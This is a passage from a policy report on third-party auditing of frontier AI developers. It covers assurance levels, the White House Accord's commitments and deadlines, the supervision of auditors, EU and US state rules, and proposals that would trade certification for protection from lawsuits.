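At AAL-3, the auditors no longer depend on the company's list. They can examine any system, read internal messages about security, and compare records of computing power with the models the company says it has, so a large undisclosed training run would probably show up. Software alerts them when a new copy of the weights appears. After a year, they might conclude that every known copy stayed under the two-person rule and that nobody made an unapproved copy. They could be wrong if somebody had tampered with the monitoring software or the chips. An employee might also carry the weights out of a data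 centre on a USB stick, which Brundage and colleagues give as an example of a small act that is hard to detect.

At AAL-4, the auditors plan for the company trying to fool them. Several teams work separately, so that one bribed or careless team cannot spoil the result. They take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, make unannounced visits, and offer rewards to employees who report a theft. The auditors could then conclude that they would quickly detect any copying, even if senior managers tried to hide it. The authors borrow this standard from arms control because they think governments may one day need it to check an AI agreement between the United States and China.

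Quick detection is less useful against the theft of model weights than against most other failures. A company can switch a disabled filter back on the day auditors discover it, but it cannot take back weights that a thief has copied. Even the strongest conclusion about detection therefore has to come with evidence that the safeguards prevent copying.

### What a level says about the company

An AAL measures how much assurance an audit provides, not how well the company performed, so auditors could conclude with high assurance, at AAL-3, that a company's security is dreadful. Companies will be tempted to advertise a high level as a good grade, much as some now describe a certified management system as if it were a certified product. The level also means little without the audit's scope, because an AAL-2 audit of safeguards against biological weapons is no evidence about the security of the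 model's weights. Brundage and colleagues would require every report to state the level and the scope, along with anything the auditors did not examine and why. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst about what it withheld.

Each conclusion would hold only under stated conditions, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if those changed materially. This suits AI better than a certificate that lasts three years. However, there is no agreement on how much a model must change before an auditor must review it again. A strict rule would repeatedly invalidate the certificate of a company that adjusts its filters every week, but a loose one could let an important adjustment go unreviewed.

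AAL-3 comes closest to assessing how a company behaves when keeping a promise conflicts with its interests, because auditors would watch managers make major decisions. Suppose a model fails a safety test a week before a rival's launch. An AAL-3 auditor could see the messages in which managers argued about whether to delay or release the model, and whether they changed the test afterwards, while an AAL-2 auditor might only read a tidy record of the decision later.

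Managers may behave better while auditors are watching, so an audit would not show how they would behave unobserved. This matters less if the auditing is continuous, because customers mainly need to know how the company behaves under the conditions in which they will rely on it, and those conditions would include the auditing.

### Paying and supervising the auditors

Under the proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in a company they audit, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and its client. No single client should provide too much of an audit firm's income. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If a specialist firm's only clients were the six companies in the White House Accord, and they all paid equal fees, each would provide 16.7% of its income, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier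 AI may need a higher limit because it has so few companies. A large accounting firm could easily meet the existing limits but would have to hire or borrow people who understand how developers train models.

They would also like companies to stop paying their own auditors, with progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, the money would have to come from another source. The Gujarat experiment supports changing who pays auditors, although it also changed several other things.

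A private, non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would oversee the auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its accounts turned out to be fraudulent. The AI version would write standards for auditors, accredit them, and inspect their work, for example by having another firm repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards, but as a private body it could pay more than government salaries. Several governments would appoint board members, many of them from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for any one interest to control the overseer.

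PCAOB inspections show that accredited auditors still need checking. In 2023, inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits for their risk. Still, these were experienced firms applying standards that accountants have refined for decades. An AI overseer would have much newer standards and would have to recruit inspectors from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers.

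### The White House Accord

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, as did Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls also cover biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
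2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Large banks have organised their risk management in a similar way for years. This lets auditors report to someone other than the managers whose work they criticise. It protects them less when one person controls the company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace the directors on the committee.

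The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
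| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the team and the auditor are there "to monitor model safety". That is a different job from the one in the accord. Monitoring models is one of a company's safeguards, and an auditor should judge whether those safeguards work, so a firm that did both would be checking its own work.

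The schedule adds to this problem, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. A company short of time might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be reluctant to call them inadequate.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also sums up its terms as "police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president, speaking at the White House, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord does say that it may eventually make sense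 to turn the measures into law.

The table compares what the companies have publicly agreed with the proposal for assurance levels:

| Question | The accord and its deadlines | The proposal of Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Minimum internal standards; the companies will meet to develop more | Shared standards, approved by a government |
| Auditor's qualifications | Undefined | Accreditation, with specialist endorsements |
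| Scope | Controls on models | The whole company, in four areas of risk |
| Publication | Reports to a board committee | A public summary, which the auditor confirms is fair |
| Completion | No date | Repeated audits, with monitoring in between |
| Penalties | None for missing a commitment | Auditors can lose accreditation; penalties for developers would depend on the law |

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, mainly criticises the accord because it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

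Schellman sells this kind of assessment, and it certified the AI management systems of Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it more business and keep out some competitors, which is a reason to be careful with her remedies, such as accreditation. But the gap she describes is real. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who does not run an audit firm, makes a similar complaint in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

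Mascellino's list of risks does not include the theft of model weights or harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A company could apparently keep all four commitments without any outsider checking whether its weights are secure. It could also choose what kind of outsider to hire, because the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". A year-long examination of the company would qualify, and a few days of tests on one model might too.

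The December statement, as The Jerusalem Post reports it, names no auditor for any of the six companies. Anthropic already works with METR and others, and might count one of them as its auditor. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If that board gained the power to approve auditors or read their reports, it could fill some of the gaps.

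### Hiring auditors before standards exist

There is a good case for starting audits immediately, because auditors learn what to look for partly by doing audits. METR started reviewing Anthropic's reports without any agreed standard, and those early reviews still found errors that Anthropic corrected. If a committee spent two years writing rules first, the rules might cover models that nobody used any more. Many industries also waited for a disaster before adopting stronger oversight. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began to require approval of new drugs only after elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

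Companies under a deadline may hire whichever auditor is available and undemanding. Suppose one firm offers a three-week review for $300,000 and another wants six months of access to internal records for $1 million. Both reviews would satisfy the accord, and if neither firm publishes its report, the public cannot tell the difference. The lenient firm then takes clients from the thorough one and gains experience and influence over later standards. The textile plants in Gujarat paid too little for proper audits even though their rules were much more detailed than the accord.

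This danger comes mainly from secrecy, so companies could reduce it before anyone agrees on technical standards. AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluators, already calls for disclosure of who did the work, what they examined, what access they lacked and what limits the company placed on publication. It also forbids payment that depends on the result. The six companies could adopt it in their first contracts. Customers could then recognise a weak audit and ask why the company had chosen it.

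Parts of the accounting profession are trying to move faster too. Desai points to a joint offering from the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and a company called AIUC, which combines a SOC 2 report on a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The offering is for businesses that sell AI agents, so people would learn little from it about how a frontier developer decides whether to release a model. But quarterly testing matches the pace of change in AI products much more closely than a yearly audit does.

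### What binding rules require

The EU's code of practice has the most specific duties. For the most capable models, companies that sign its safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for severe risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators in good time and could not find any. The second exception is realistic while experts are scarce, but a company could avoid scrutiny by searching half-heartedly.

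Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding and allows the EU's AI Office to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers mostly cover models, so a developer could comply fully without an outsider ever examining how its managers make decisions.

California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Large developers must disclose how much outsiders were involved in their risk assessments, but they do not have to involve any. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 and also does not require companies to hire an auditor.

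Brundage and colleagues judge that, of the proposal's four areas of risk, the two state laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms. They judge that the EU code fully covers the first three and partly covers social harms. Even where a law covers an area, auditors may have little to measure against, because the law often requires a safety policy without saying how safe the policy must make the company.

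Three major proposals for frontier AI were before members of the US Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as examiners work inside large banks.

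Government evaluators could have a legal right to see records, and would not depend on the company for fees or future invitations. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they do not want one institution to control all AI oversight. The two approaches could be combined if a regulator set the criteria and punished bad audits while private firms did most of the testing.

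A government could also start by buying AI for hospitals or the armed forces only from audited developers. This would need less new law, but it would miss companies that do not sell to the government. For example, it could miss Safe Superintelligence, which puts little emphasis on selling products.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Some people would encourage audits by offering certified companies legal protection. Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed in 2025 that governments license private bodies to certify developers, and that certified developers be protected from many lawsuits over what their customers do with AI. California's SB 813, as introduced that year, had a similar plan, under which certified developers would have had a defence if sued over injuries or property damage.

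Supporters want to give companies a reason to volunteer for audits. Courts have not settled how careful an AI developer must be, so a company can follow every known precaution and still lose an expensive case years later. If a certificate removed much of that uncertainty, many companies might accept deep audits they would otherwise resist. The argument is most persuasive for misuse that a developer could not have prevented. If a criminal gets round the best available safeguards, holding the developer responsible may do little to improve those safeguards.

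The objection is that lawsuits also give companies a reason to be careful. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $2 billion. If the developer has to pay for the damage, its average loss is $20 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance of an accident saves the developer $10 million a year, so it is worth buying for $5 million a year. But if a certificate shields the developer from 90% of the damages, the same safeguard saves it only $1 million a year, and the developer will not buy it unless the certifier insists.

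The certifier's standards would therefore have to replace most of the pressure that the courts had applied. If certifiers competed for clients, a developer could choose the one with the easiest standards, and injured people could be left with nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They are open to a narrow shield, and think the case for one is strongest when good practice could not have stopped the misuse. The co-authors include people with quite different views on this. One of them, the law professor Gabriel Weil, has argued for making AI developers liable for more of the harm they cause, even when they were careful.

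Even without a special law, a developer that acted on a thorough audit can cite this in court as evidence that it took reasonable care, and a judge can give that evidence as much weight as the audit deserves. Insurers could also charge audited companies less. Unlike a certifier, an insurer loses money if it trusts a bad audit, although it is unlikely to cover the full cost of the worst disasters.

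Auditors may need protection from liability. A small audit firm that earns $500,000 could face a claim for hundreds of millions if it criticises a developer and the share price falls, or if it passes a developer and an accident follows. It might sensibly refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice, as long as the developer or the auditor remains responsible for any harm within the scope of the audit. But until someone writes down what recognised practice is, a court would have difficulty deciding which auditors had followed it.
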